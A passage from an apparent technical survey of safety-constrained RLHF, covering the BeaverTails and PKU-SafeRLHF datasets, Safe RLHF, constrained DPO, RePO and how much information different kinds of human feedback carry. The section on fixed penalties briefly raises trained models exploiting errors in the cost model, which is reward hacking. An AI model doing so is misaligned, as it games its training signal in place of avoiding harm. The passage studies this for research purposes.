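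Each label applies to a single response, so the designer still has to set any limit on average harm. The labels also don't cover harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a series of answers that are each harmless but together help someone commit a crime.

The prompts in BeaverTails, and most of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, are meant to provoke harmful answers. Their helpfulness labels therefore provide little information about ordinary requests, such as editing a letter, where safety hardly matters. The PKU-SafeRLHF guide also lets annotators discard questions that require expert knowledge in subjects such as programming, finance or physics. This avoids unreliable labels but removes some cases where harm is hardest to recognise. The conference version acknowledges that legal, medical and financial uses would need more specialised annotation.

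Finally, the responses in the two text datasets come from small models that often comply with openly harmful requests. Ji and colleagues chose models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for PKU-SafeRLHF so that academic researchers could train similar models on a single server. A newer model may refuse the bribery request every time but give subtly bad advice about the lawsuit. These datasets contain few comparisons that would train a cost model to detect such advice.

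Newer responses wouldn't necessarily be harder to label. BeaverTails compared how people, GPT-4 and a trained classifier judged four models' responses to 140 harmful prompts. The three judges disagreed more about the two Alpaca models than about Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, which gave mostly safe answers. Labels for a safer model might therefore be more consistent, but annotators would have to read many more responses to find the unsafe ones.

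## Training one language model from separate or combined labels

Researchers have used these labels to test whether a language model learns better from separate judgements of helpfulness and harm than from one combined judgement. They have also tested whether training should subtract the learned harm score as a fixed penalty or keep it under a limit. Much of this work builds on *Safe RLHF*, in which Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B over three rounds.

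### One round of Safe RLHF

In each round, the current language model wrote three to six responses to every prompt, and annotators labeled each response for safety and compared the responses separately for helpfulness and harm. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also tried to provoke harmful answers and added the prompts that worked.

The reward model and the cost model both start as copies of LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca-7B, with the last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. On test data from the first round, the reward model matched the annotators' judgements on 78 per cent of helpfulness comparisons. The cost model matched them on 74 per cent of harm comparisons and 96 per cent of safety labels, though its agreement on safety labels fell to about 85 per cent in later rounds.

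The language model then answers prompts, the two models score each complete answer, and PPO adjusts the language model to increase

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda},$$

where x is the prompt, y the answer, R the reward, C the cost and λ the Lagrange multiplier. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the training signal from growing with the multiplier. When λ is 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and when λ is 4, cost has 80 per cent of the weight. A further term penalises the language model for drifting away from the version that started the round, because the learned scores become less reliable on text unlike the text that annotators judged.

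The limit applies to the average cost rather than to every response, so the algorithm tracks a moving average of recent costs. It alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k \big(\bar{C} + d\big),$$

where C̄ is the moving average, α the step size and d the constant that sets the limit. In the first round d was 0, so the average cost could be at most 0. In the next two rounds d was 3, which lowered the limit to −3.

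With the first round's settings, λ starts at 1 and α is 0.01. An average cost of 5 raises λ to 1.05, and an average of −5 lowers it to 0.95. The update changes the logarithm of λ, so λ can never reach zero, unlike the delivery robot's multiplier. λ also changes slowly when it is small. At 0.1, an average cost of 5 raises it by only 0.5 per cent, so a very low λ takes a long time to rise again if the model resumes giving harmful answers.

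After three rounds, the share of responses that annotators labelled harmful had fallen from 53 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. Every round added new prompts and labels as well as more training, so these results don't show how much the separate labels or the cost limit contributed. Dai and colleagues ran smaller experiments based on the first round to measure that.

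### One overall preference or two separate ones

To test the effect of combining the labels, the researchers asked annotators for one overall preference on each pair of first-round responses. They then trained a single reward model on these preferences and used ordinary PPO, with no cost model or multiplier. GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B. The model had become much more helpful, but its harmlessness had improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

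Annotators also agreed with each other less often on the overall preference (62 per cent) than on helpfulness (69 per cent) or harm (67 per cent). Dai and colleagues count this as an advantage of dual annotation. Two careful annotators may agree that response A is more helpful and response B less harmful, but choose differently because one of them cares more about harm. Asking two separate questions removes this source of disagreement, but whoever sets the cost limit then has to decide the trade-off between helpfulness and harm.

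Agreement also varies between projects. BeaverTails annotators made separate comparisons under similar guidelines, but agreed only about as often as the Safe RLHF annotators did on the combined judgement. Differences in the responses or in annotator training can evidently affect agreement as much as whether annotators answer one question or two.

Annotators agreed with the researchers at least 90 per cent of the time on separate labels, but less than 80 per cent of the time on combined ones. The first figure partly reflects the project's rules, because researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90 per cent of the sample they checked. Annotators also had trouble at first understanding the distinction between the two criteria, and Dai and colleagues wrote a guide with examples to explain it.

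Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with PKU-SafeRLHF on the three Alpaca models. Each percentage in the table is the share of comparisons in which the trained model beat its own starting version.

| Starting model | Criterion | Single-preference labels | Dual labels | Dual labels from BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 76.8% |
| Alpaca1 | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 83.7% |
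| Alpaca2 | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 78.7% |
| Alpaca2 | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 63.8% |
| Alpaca3 | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 74.9% |
| Alpaca3 | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 77.1% |

Within PKU-SafeRLHF, dual labels did better in all six rows. The advantage was 3 to 6 percentage points for helpfulness. For harmlessness it was more than 5 points on Alpaca2 and Alpaca3, but only 0.4 points on Alpaca1.

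The models differed in training algorithm as well as label type. Ji and colleagues trained the models with single-preference labels using PPO, and those with dual labels using the version of PPO that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier. They used the same learning rates, number of passes through the data and restraint on drift for both, which rules out some other explanations.

The amount of labelling probably differed too. Ji and colleagues list a dataset size of 20,000 for each method. If that number counts pairs of responses, the single-preference model learned from 20,000 judgements and the dual-label model from 80,000 (20,000 helpfulness comparisons, 20,000 harm comparisons and 40,000 safety labels). Some of these are redundant, as in the bribery example, but a laboratory with a fixed budget might still do better to spend it on combined judgements of many more pairs, which the experiment doesn't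 test.

Training a third model on dual labels with a fixed penalty would help to separate these explanations. The benefit would come from the labels if this model matched the one with the adjustable multiplier, and from the algorithm if it did no better than the single-preference model. The fourth combination, single-preference labels with an adjustable multiplier, is harder to test because a single reward model provides no separate cost to limit.

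The last column of the table shows that the dataset mattered more than the form of the labels. Switching from BeaverTails to PKU-SafeRLHF while keeping dual labels raised harmlessness on Alpaca2 by 30 points. For every model and on both criteria, training on even the single-preference labels from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on the dual labels from BeaverTails, possibly because the responses in PKU-SafeRLHF came from these same three models, so the labels covered the kinds of mistakes the models made.

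Win rates against a weak starting model can also hide large differences. On Alpaca1, the two models trained on dual labels from different datasets beat the starting model on harmlessness at similar rates, 86.5 and 83.7 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first should then beat the second about 56 per cent of the time, but it won 88 per cent when Ji and colleagues compared the two directly. They don't report a direct comparison between the single-preference and dual-label models, so that gap could be quite different from the few points in the table.

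### A classifier in place of the cost model

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cost model needs harm comparisons as well as safety labels. They replaced that model with a classifier that only separates safe responses from unsafe ones and used the classifier's raw output as the cost. According to GPT-4's judgements, this version reduced harm much less than the full method.

A likely explanation is that a classifier is not directly trained to rank unsafe responses against each other, although it may be less confident that the milder ones are unsafe. A cost model also trained on harm comparisons can reward partial improvement before the language model has learned to refuse.

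Dai and colleagues did not run a separate test without the safety labels. Without the zero point that the labels provide, only the fixed penalty would remain, which they also tested.

### Seven fixed penalties against an adjustable one

The fixed-penalty test is the closest of these experiments to a controlled comparison, because it keeps the same labels and changes only how training combines the two learned scores. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100.

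The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but those models still improved less, as judged by GPT-4, than the one trained with the adjustable multiplier. Dai and colleagues present the win rates only as a plot and report no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap could be due to chance.

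The highest weights may also have made it easier for models to exploit errors in the cost model. The formula for the fixed penalty, unlike the one for the multiplier, doesn't divide by 1 plus the weight. If training followed this formula exactly, a weight of 100 made the cost signal a hundred times larger but left the restraint on drift unchanged.

In the earlier example with two routes, no fixed penalty could reliably make the robot take the risky route 40 per cent of the time. A language model trained this way is different because of the restraint on drift. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the best policy for a given penalty λ has the form

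$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the restraint. A response becomes more likely if its penalised score is high, but its probability changes gradually with the penalty.

Suppose a language model can give either a safe response, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0, or a risky one, with a reward of 3 and a cost of 1. The starting model gives each response half the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the risky response.

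| Fixed penalty | No restraint | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 100% | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | Any share | 50% | 50% |
| 2.04 | 0% | 40% | 49% |
| 2.1 | 0% | 27% | 48% |
| 2.41 | 0% | 2% | 40% |

If the average cost may be at most 0.4, a penalty of 2.04 gives exactly the right mixture when β is 0.1, and a penalty of 2.41 does when β is 1. More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if some policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit, there is a penalty whose best policy solves the problem with the limit. The restraint makes this best policy unique, so training cannot end up with a different policy that scores equally well.

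The fixed penalties in Safe RLHF failed even though, in principle, some fixed weight would have led to the same final model as the adjustable multiplier. Dai and colleagues may have missed that weight, since they tested none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. Alternatively, changing the weight during training may help a neural network reach a good policy that it would not find if trained with the final weight from the start. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that trying seven widely spaced weights was not enough.

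### Searching for the penalty without reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues use this result in their method, constrained DPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a simpler alternative to training with PPO, in which the model writes new responses that are then scored. DPO trains the model on a fixed set of response pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.

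DPO needs one preferred response in each pair, but dual annotation may give two different winners. Constrained DPO resolves this by scoring both responses with reward and cost models that are already trained, subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, and marking the response with the higher result as preferred. In an invented example, response A has a reward of 4 and a cost of 6, and response B has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. A wins by 3.4 to 2.2 when λ is 0.1, but B wins by 2.8 to 1.6 when λ is 0.4. The preference changes at λ = 0.25.

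After training on these preferences, the model writes four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the cost model estimates their average cost. The algorithm updates the penalty like a Lagrange multiplier, then relabels all the pairs and trains again. After 15 rounds, it keeps the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit. The penalty doesn't change within a round, so this amounts to an automated search for a good fixed penalty.

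Liu and colleagues trained on 15,000 entries from BeaverTails, starting from a version of Llama-2-7B already trained to imitate responses from that dataset. The limit on average cost was 0, and the penalty settled at about 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO for helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, penalty 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
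| Constrained DPO, penalty 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The first four rows share a base model, so they are the fairest comparison. Training for helpfulness alone more than tripled the reward but made the responses more harmful. A penalty of 0.4 brought the average cost just under the limit and kept about two thirds of that reward. A penalty of 1 pushed the cost much further below the limit than necessary and reduced the reward more.

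The last row is less comparable. Liu and colleagues used the released Safe RLHF model, which started from Alpaca-7B and the older LLaMA-7B, so its lower reward may come from a weaker base model as well as from the training method. Its average cost on these prompts, −11.64, is also far below the limit of 0 used in its first round. A model that stays further under the limit would be expected to earn less reward, whichever algorithm trained it.

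The right penalty can also depend heavily on the setup. Dai and colleagues classed 0.5 as too low in their experiment, but 0.4 was enough to meet the limit in this one. The base models, optimisers and tests all differed, so copying a penalty from one project to another is risky. Copying a limit is somewhat safer if the projects use the same cost model, because the algorithm will search for a suitable penalty again.

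Constrained DPO also needs less computing power, and Liu and colleagues trained it on a single graphics processor. Their proof does not cover one shortcut in their implementation. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, so the response with the lower penalised score sometimes wins. The implementation always chooses the response with the higher score, however small the difference, and so discards information about how close the two scores were.

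### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

A model whose average cost is just below zero can still give many harmful answers. The constrained DPO model with a penalty of 0.4 had an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.7. If the costs followed a bell curve, about 49 per cent of its responses would be above zero, the cost model's boundary for harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this model gave more harmful responses than the one with a penalty of 1. In one example, a user asks how to smuggle illegal goods across a border. The model with the higher penalty describes permits and customs clearance, while the one with the lower penalty explains how to find and scout a smuggling route.

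Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is harmful. This can happen because learned costs can be negative.

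Their method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero before taking the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{C(x,y),\, 0\}\big].$$

The two answers now count as 0 and 5, for an average of 2.5. This average can be zero only if the language model never gives an answer that the cost model judges harmful, so a limit of zero becomes a hard constraint on every response.

RePO divides each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. For safe answers, it adjusts the language model only to increase helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it weighs the reward against the cost, using a penalty that never falls. The penalty grows as long as any answers in the batch are unsafe, up to a maximum that the designer sets. In Safe RLHF, the multiplier on the cost shrinks whenever the average cost is below the limit, even if many individual answers are harmful.

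Peng and colleagues tested this difference on a model whose average cost was already below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make the model safer, but training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

They also used three methods to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with the same reward and cost models. One was SACPO, a variant of DPO that trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other. The change in helpfulness is relative to the starting model.

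| Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Responses with cost at most 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 7.51 | 41.6% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% |

The Safe RLHF model has the same problem on a larger scale. Its average cost was almost 7 below zero, yet the cost model still classed 23 per cent of its responses as harmful. RePO reduced that share to 9 per cent without lowering helpfulness. On a mostly different set of prompts, GPT-4 rated 46 per cent of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, compared with 69 per cent of the RePO model's.

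Peng and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of how negative costs are handled, since that is the main difference between the two methods. But RePO's handling of them also makes the safety requirement much stricter. A designer could also make Safe RLHF stricter by lowering the limit on average cost, as Dai and colleagues did when they set it to −3. Comparing two models with the same average cost would show whether RePO distributes harm better or simply allows less of it. The stricter requirement did not make the RePO model less helpful, although SACPO improved helpfulness more while leaving nearly half of the responses unsafe.

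RePO also can't guarantee that every answer is safe. A language model normally gives every possible response some probability, however small, and because the penalty is capped, a harmful answer could be helpful enough to outweigh it. Peng and colleagues aim for safety on nearly all responses. The cost model also makes mistakes, and once it scores a harmful answer below zero, that answer's cost no longer affects training under RePO. The usual penalty would still push the model toward answers with even lower costs, which leaves some margin for error.

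PbCRL's dead zone also makes it harder for safe runs to offset unsafe ones, but PbCRL still limits the average. An average limit suits a robot whose designer allows a certain number of collisions. RePO suits a designer who would not accept one harmful answer in exchange for several very safe ones. These standards differ, so a test that scores only the share of safe responses will favour RePO, while one that scores reward within a limit on average cost may not.

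RePO also makes penalties and constraints harder to tell apart. Its penalty applies only to harmful answers, so a high weight does not push the model to make safe answers even safer, whereas it did in the *Safe RLHF* tests. The heating controllers with a very large penalty outside the comfort band behaved like those with a hard limit for the same reason. A designer might get much the same result by choosing a large fixed weight for RePO at the start, though Peng and colleagues don't report such a test.

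### Two scores from the same people

All of these experiments compare ways of combining human labels, since both the reward and the cost come from people's judgements. Even with a fixed penalty, the designer specifies only its weight.

Changing the multiplier also can't correct an error that the reward model and the cost model share, such as favouring long refusals. Researchers have no true cost they could use to detect the error.

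Researchers could include a written cost by choosing a narrower kind of harm, such as revealing a password that the language model has access to but must never disclose. Software could assign a cost of 1 to every answer that contains the password, while annotators compare the same answers without seeing that cost. The researchers could then train one model with the written cost and another with the annotators' labels, and count how often each reveals the password.

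## Giving each form of specification the same information

In the password example, software could check every answer the language model writes during training, while annotators would judge only a sample. If the model trained on the written cost leaked the password less often, the reason may be that the cost was written down, or that the model had more information. Giving both models the same number of labels would not show which explanation is right, because some labels convey much more information than others.

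### How many bits a label can carry

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An annotator who must pick one of two responses therefore supplies at most 1 bit. A dual-annotated pair has two comparisons and two safety labels, so it supplies at most 4 bits, which may partly explain why dual labels did better than single-preference ones. In datasets like BeaverTails, which rank every safe response above every unsafe one, only 12 of the 16 possible combinations of answers can occur, so the maximum is log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits.

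Suppose an agent trains for ten million steps and a cost function returns 0 or 1 at each one. That makes ten million answers, 500 times as many as the 20,000 queries PbCRL used. But if 1 per cent of steps are unsafe, each answer carries only 0.08 bits on average, because nearly all of them are "safe", as expected. Together the answers carry at most about 800,000 bits, rather than ten million, and the true figure is lower because neighbouring steps usually get the same answer.

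The designer may have supplied far less information than the software's ten million runs of the cost function would suggest. If they chose the function from a list of 1,000 candidates, about 10 bits are enough to identify it, and further answers can't reveal anything more about that choice.

Errors reduce the information in a label. If an annotator is right with probability q, whatever the item, each yes-or-no label carries at most

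$$I(q) = 1 + q\log_2 q + (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits.

| Accuracy | Most bits per label | Labels needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | – |

To provide the same information, an annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time has to label more than four times as many items as one who is right 90 per cent of the time. If BeaverTails annotators made independent errors and found all items equally hard, their agreement rates would imply an accuracy of about 90 per cent on safety labels and 73 to 75 per cent on comparisons. A dual-annotated pair would then carry at most about 1.4 bits instead of 4, three quarters of them from the safety labels.

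The formula assumes that errors only remove information, so it underestimates how much information comparisons provide. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the split in annotators' answers also shows how far apart two runs are.

### Why a bit may not help

The robot learns nothing from a comparison between a clean delivery and a run in which it smashes every vase and never arrives, because the clean delivery is better by any plausible standard. An answer can also provide a full bit of information and still not change what the robot should do, so avoiding easy pairs isn't enough.

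Suppose a laboratory thinks the designer's penalty for touching a vase is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50 points. An annotator compares a run with one touch against a run with none that took 25 seconds longer. Each second deducts one point, so the annotator's answer shows whether the penalty is above 25, which is one bit of information. But the curved route is best for any penalty between 3 and 40, and it remains the best guess after either answer.

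If the clean run took only 3 seconds longer, the answer would show whether the penalty is above 3. The laboratory already expects a yes with 94 per cent probability, so this answer gives only 0.33 bits on average, less than the answer to the other question. But a no would send the robot straight through the vases, while no answer to the other question could change the route.

How a laboratory chooses its questions can matter as much as how many it asks. Lee and colleagues tested this on B-Pref's four-legged walking task, using 2,000 comparisons from an annotator that could call two clips equal. When they chose pairs the reward model was uncertain about, the annotator called more pairs equal than when they chose at random, but the agents performed better. Two laboratories could therefore collect 2,000 labels from the same annotator and get quite different amounts of useful information.

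### Six kinds of feedback from one reward

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback for the same tasks. They used ten environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with simulated driving. For each environment, they collected recordings from agents at different stages of training and cut them into segments of up to 50 steps.

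| Feedback | What one item contains | Most bits per item |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a segment | 3.3 |
| Comparison | The better of two segments | 1 |
| Demonstration | A segment by an expert agent | No fixed ceiling |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a given segment | No fixed ceiling |
| Description | The average reward for a group of similar states and actions | No fixed ceiling |
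| Descriptive preference | The better of two such groups | 1 |

Metz and colleagues used 10,000 items of each kind. By the ceilings in the table, 10,000 ratings could carry at most 33,000 bits, while 10,000 comparisons could carry at most 10,000 bits. The ceilings also overstate what the learner can use. The reward model treats a demonstration as a single comparison, learning only that the expert's segment is better than a segment of random behaviour, although the expert's segment is a very good example.

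Metz and colleagues used one parameter to match the noise across all forms of specification. For ratings and descriptions, they added random noise in proportion to the range of possible values. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying rewards and reversed the choice if the order changed, so close pairs flipped most often. For demonstrations, they added noise to the recorded states and actions without rerunning the simulation. They consider these kinds of noise comparable, but the same setting may not remove the same amount of information from each form, because there is no common scale for a distorted movement and a reversed choice.

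With error-free feedback, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts, but on Swimmer and Ant the agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions were also the most robust when Metz and colleagues added errors to the feedback. Errors in descriptions had a large effect only on Swimmer, where agents did better than with error-free descriptions. Metz and colleagues attribute this improvement to implicit regularisation, in which errors keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Errors in ratings and comparisons reduced the learned reward's correlation with the true reward more than errors in descriptions did.

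The success of descriptions is less surprising given how the simulation produced them. Software sorted all the recorded states and actions into 10,000 groups and reported the average true reward in each, which is close to providing the reward function as a table. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people would be difficult.

The results for descriptive preferences are harder to explain by counting bits. Each preference carries at most 1 bit, less than a third of the maximum for a rating, yet descriptive preferences generally led to better agents. A likely reason is that a rating summarizes as many as 50 steps without showing which were good, while a descriptive preference applies to particular states and actions. The same problem arose in RLSF with labels on long segments.

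Demonstrations and corrections had a further disadvantage because they came from expert agents rather than directly from the true reward. The four Walker2d experts had average returns ranging from 3,717 to 5,860. The simulation kept the best of their attempts from each starting point, but weak results for demonstrations could still be partly due to the experts' performance.

The ranking also depends on the amount of feedback. When Metz and colleagues used fewer items, comparisons did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions lost more of their value. Metz and colleagues drew the smaller samples from the full dataset without recalculating the rating scale or the groups, so they caution that this test may be unfair to ratings and descriptions. Even so, a laboratory that tested only 10,000 items of each kind of feedback would not learn which kind is best when feedback is scarce.

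### How much ambiguity each kind of feedback leaves

Machine teaching is the study of which examples a teacher who knows the right answer should show a learner. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use it to measure how far different kinds of feedback narrow down a reward function. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher makes no mistakes. If the teacher prefers run A to run B, the weights w must satisfy

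$$w \cdot \big(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B)\big) \ge 0,$$

where Φ adds up the features along a run, counting later steps for less.

For the delivery robot, the features could be seconds and touches. Suppose a teacher prefers an 11-second run with no touches to an 8-second run with one touch. If we ignore the discount for later steps, this answer rules out every reward that penalizes a touch less than three extra seconds. The remaining ambiguity is the share of possible weights that agree with all the teacher's answers so far.

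Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons leave less ambiguity than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops, in which the teacher halts a run before it gets worse. A demonstration shows that one run is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting state, but it doesn't show how to rank two poor runs. A correction also compares two runs with the same start. A full set of comparisons includes all these pairs and many others.

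The proof therefore depends heavily on which comparisons are available. The teacher must be able to compare any two runs, including runs that start in different places. Larian and colleagues also assume that at least one comparison provides information the other kind of feedback doesn't already imply. For corrections, this requires at least two starting states. If the delivery robot always left from the same door, unlimited corrections could cover every pair that comparisons cover, and comparisons would lose their advantage.

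A laboratory may have good reasons to restrict comparisons in this way, for example by showing people only Safety Gym clips that start from the same layout. But this leaves out some of the comparisons that the theorem needs. No one could make all the comparisons in practice anyway, since even 1,000 runs form 499,500 pairs.

With few queries, the result was different. Larian and colleagues tested each kind of feedback on a small gridworld with two features, using 1 to 20 randomly chosen queries, and averaged the remaining ambiguity over 100 repetitions. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. Comparisons left much more at first, but almost as little by 15 to 20 queries. Corrections and emergency stops levelled off with much more ambiguity than demonstrations.

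The same number of demonstrations and comparisons also doesn't provide the same amount of information. A demonstration shows that, at every state it visits, the chosen action is at least as good as each alternative. A demonstration with five steps and four possible actions at each provides up to 15 inequalities, although some may be redundant, whereas a comparison provides one. Larian and colleagues' test shows that demonstrations are more informative per query, but not that they are more informative per inequality or per minute of a person's time.

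The choice of queries changed the ranking again in LavaMiniGrid, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping in lava. When the teacher chose queries at random, emergency stops led to better agents than comparisons between runs. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered lava, while two randomly chosen runs seldom differed in whether they touched lava. When Larian and colleagues used an algorithm to choose informative environments and queries, all four kinds of feedback led to nearly optimal behaviour in new layouts.

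They also prove that unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous in another. For example, comparing runs in a room without vases cannot show how much the designer minds a broken vase. A written cost function can cover vases even if the robot trains in a room without any. The laboratory therefore has to decide whether that coverage is an unfair advantage or part of what it wants to measure.

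### Matching the number of labels

The simplest way to equalise information is to give every form the same number of labels, as Metz and colleagues did. Anyone can check the count, and this method may suit a laboratory that pays by the label. It works best when the labels are of the same kind, such as comparisons from two groups of annotators. Otherwise, a choice between two clips, a score out of ten and a complete demonstration each count equally as one label.

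Label counts work particularly poorly for a hand-written cost function. The laboratory could count the function as one label, since the designer supplied it once, or as ten million, since the software ran it at every step. Neither number is a sensible limit on how many labels the annotators should provide.

Another option is to run the function on only 20,000 recorded steps and train a cost model on its outputs. This would make the comparison with 20,000 human labels more even, but the agent would no longer have the written function. The rule "cost is 1 when the robot touches a vase" applies in rooms that nobody has recorded, while a model trained on 20,000 examples may fail there. Designers write rules partly to get this generalisation. Without it, the experiment would compare labels from software with labels from people.

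### Matching the remaining uncertainty

A laboratory could instead give each form of specification enough feedback to leave the agent equally uncertain about the intended standard. Suppose the penalty for touching a vase is equally likely to be any of 16 values, which is 4 bits of uncertainty, and the laboratory stops giving feedback when 1 bit remains. Three well-chosen comparisons without errors would be enough. If annotators are right 90 per cent of the time, it takes at least 6 comparisons on average, and if they are right 70 per cent of the time, it takes at least 26.

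A designer who writes down the penalty leaves no uncertainty about it. The laboratory could try to match this by collecting more comparisons, but noisy answers never remove all the uncertainty. It could also make the written specification vaguer, perhaps by giving the agent two possible penalties without saying which is right. That would equalise the information, but designers don't usually write specifications this way.

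The result also depends on which standards the laboratory considers possible. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) trained robots to avoid side effects, including in a room with vases. Breaking a vase was a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor. The robot's classifier used only whether a location had a vase and whether it had a carpet, which gave three combinations. If each combination can be harmless, mild or severe, there are 27 possible penalty functions, and identifying the right one takes fewer than 5 bits.

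If the robot instead knew only its position in a room of 100 cells, and not that cells containing vases are alike, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible penalty functions, and identifying one would take about 158 bits. The same written rule can convey either amount of information, depending on what the learner already knows about which situations belong together. In the second case, the rule supplies that knowledge as well as the penalties. If a comparison gives the right features to the robot that learns from annotators, it has already given that robot much of the specification.

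Uncertainty is also hard to measure without knowing the intended standard. Anand and Saisubramanian measure the mismatch between the severity labels collected so far and the classifier's predictions. This is practical because it doesn't require the true penalties, but the labels can be misleading. In their ranking format, a person picks the safer of two actions, and the system marks the other as unacceptable. If both are safe, the person picks one at random, so the system marks a safe action as unacceptable. A classifier that learned this label perfectly would show no mismatch, even though it would wrongly predict that the action is unacceptable.

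A written cost function can also be wrong even though it leaves the agent certain about what to avoid. In Safety Gym's easier Goal environments, for example, disturbing the vase incurs no cost, which is wrong if the designer wants the vase left alone. If people compared recordings instead, the agent might be less certain about what the designer wants but closer to it.

Some uncertainty can't be matched across the forms of specification. Preference comparisons can't reveal a cost limit, so an agent that learns only from them will remain less certain about the limit than one that receives it.

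Two agents that are equally uncertain about the reward may perform differently. On Ant, Metz and colleagues' learned rewards correlated closely with the true reward, but the agents performed poorly. On Humanoid, the correlation was lower, yet some agents came close to the experts, particularly with demonstrations. Errors matter most in situations the agent encounters or can exploit, and a single measure of uncertainty doesn't identify those errors.

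### Plotting performance against budget

A third option is to test each form with several amounts of information, which avoids choosing one supposedly equal amount. The laboratory trains agents with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 items of each kind and plots their performance on the intended standard. B-Pref does this for preference comparisons, measuring how an agent's return changes with the maximum number of queries.

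Anand and Saisubramanian plot the average side-effect penalty against the query budget for several formats. Corrections generally reduced side effects with less feedback than the others, while simple approval needed more. Their budget also weights each format by the person's effort, so a correction and an approval can count differently. The order of the formats also mattered, which a single total for each format would not show. Asking for demonstrations before corrections worked better with a small budget on a box-pushing task, but corrections first worked better in the room with vases.

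On such a plot, a finished cost function is a horizontal line, since its performance doesn't depend on how many labels annotators provide. The point where the comparison curve reaches this line shows roughly how many comparisons are equivalent to one written cost function on that task, such as 5,000. The curve may never reach the line, or may rise above it if people notice harms that the function leaves out.

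The laboratory can also draw one plot for familiar rooms and another for rooms unlike the training data. If the written rule is correct and the agent has learned to follow it, the rule's line should be at about the same height in both plots. A learned cost may match the written rule in familiar rooms but do worse in new ones. Comparing the plots measures the value of generalisation without removing it from the written function or trying to convert it into a number of labels.

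A single horizontal line still doesn't show the work of getting the function right. Designers often write a draft, watch what the trained agent does and revise it, so the written form could have its own curve of performance against the number of drafts. The designer must not see the hidden score between drafts, just as when tuning a penalty weight.

Plotting still leaves some arbitrary choices. The shape of each curve depends on how the laboratory selects its queries, as the lava experiment shows, so a curve for random comparisons shouldn't be used to represent comparisons in general. The horizontal axis also needs a unit, and 1,000 demonstrations may cost far more to collect than 1,000 comparisons. The experiment also takes a lot of computation, since testing three forms at six budgets, with five training runs each, requires 90 runs for a single task.

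These problems are practical, though, and readers can see the choices behind the curves. Matching counts or uncertainty requires the laboratory to decide in advance how many human answers a written rule is worth. Plotting the curves lets it measure that number, which can differ between tasks.

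## Counting the human effort behind each specification

Hours of human work would be a better horizontal axis for such a plot than a count of labels, because every form of specification takes people time, even a cost function that they write only once. But an hour of a reinforcement learning researcher's time is not equivalent to an hour from someone hired to compare clips, so a fair account reports expert and annotator hours separately. It also separates work that a laboratory does once from work that it repeats for every new task.

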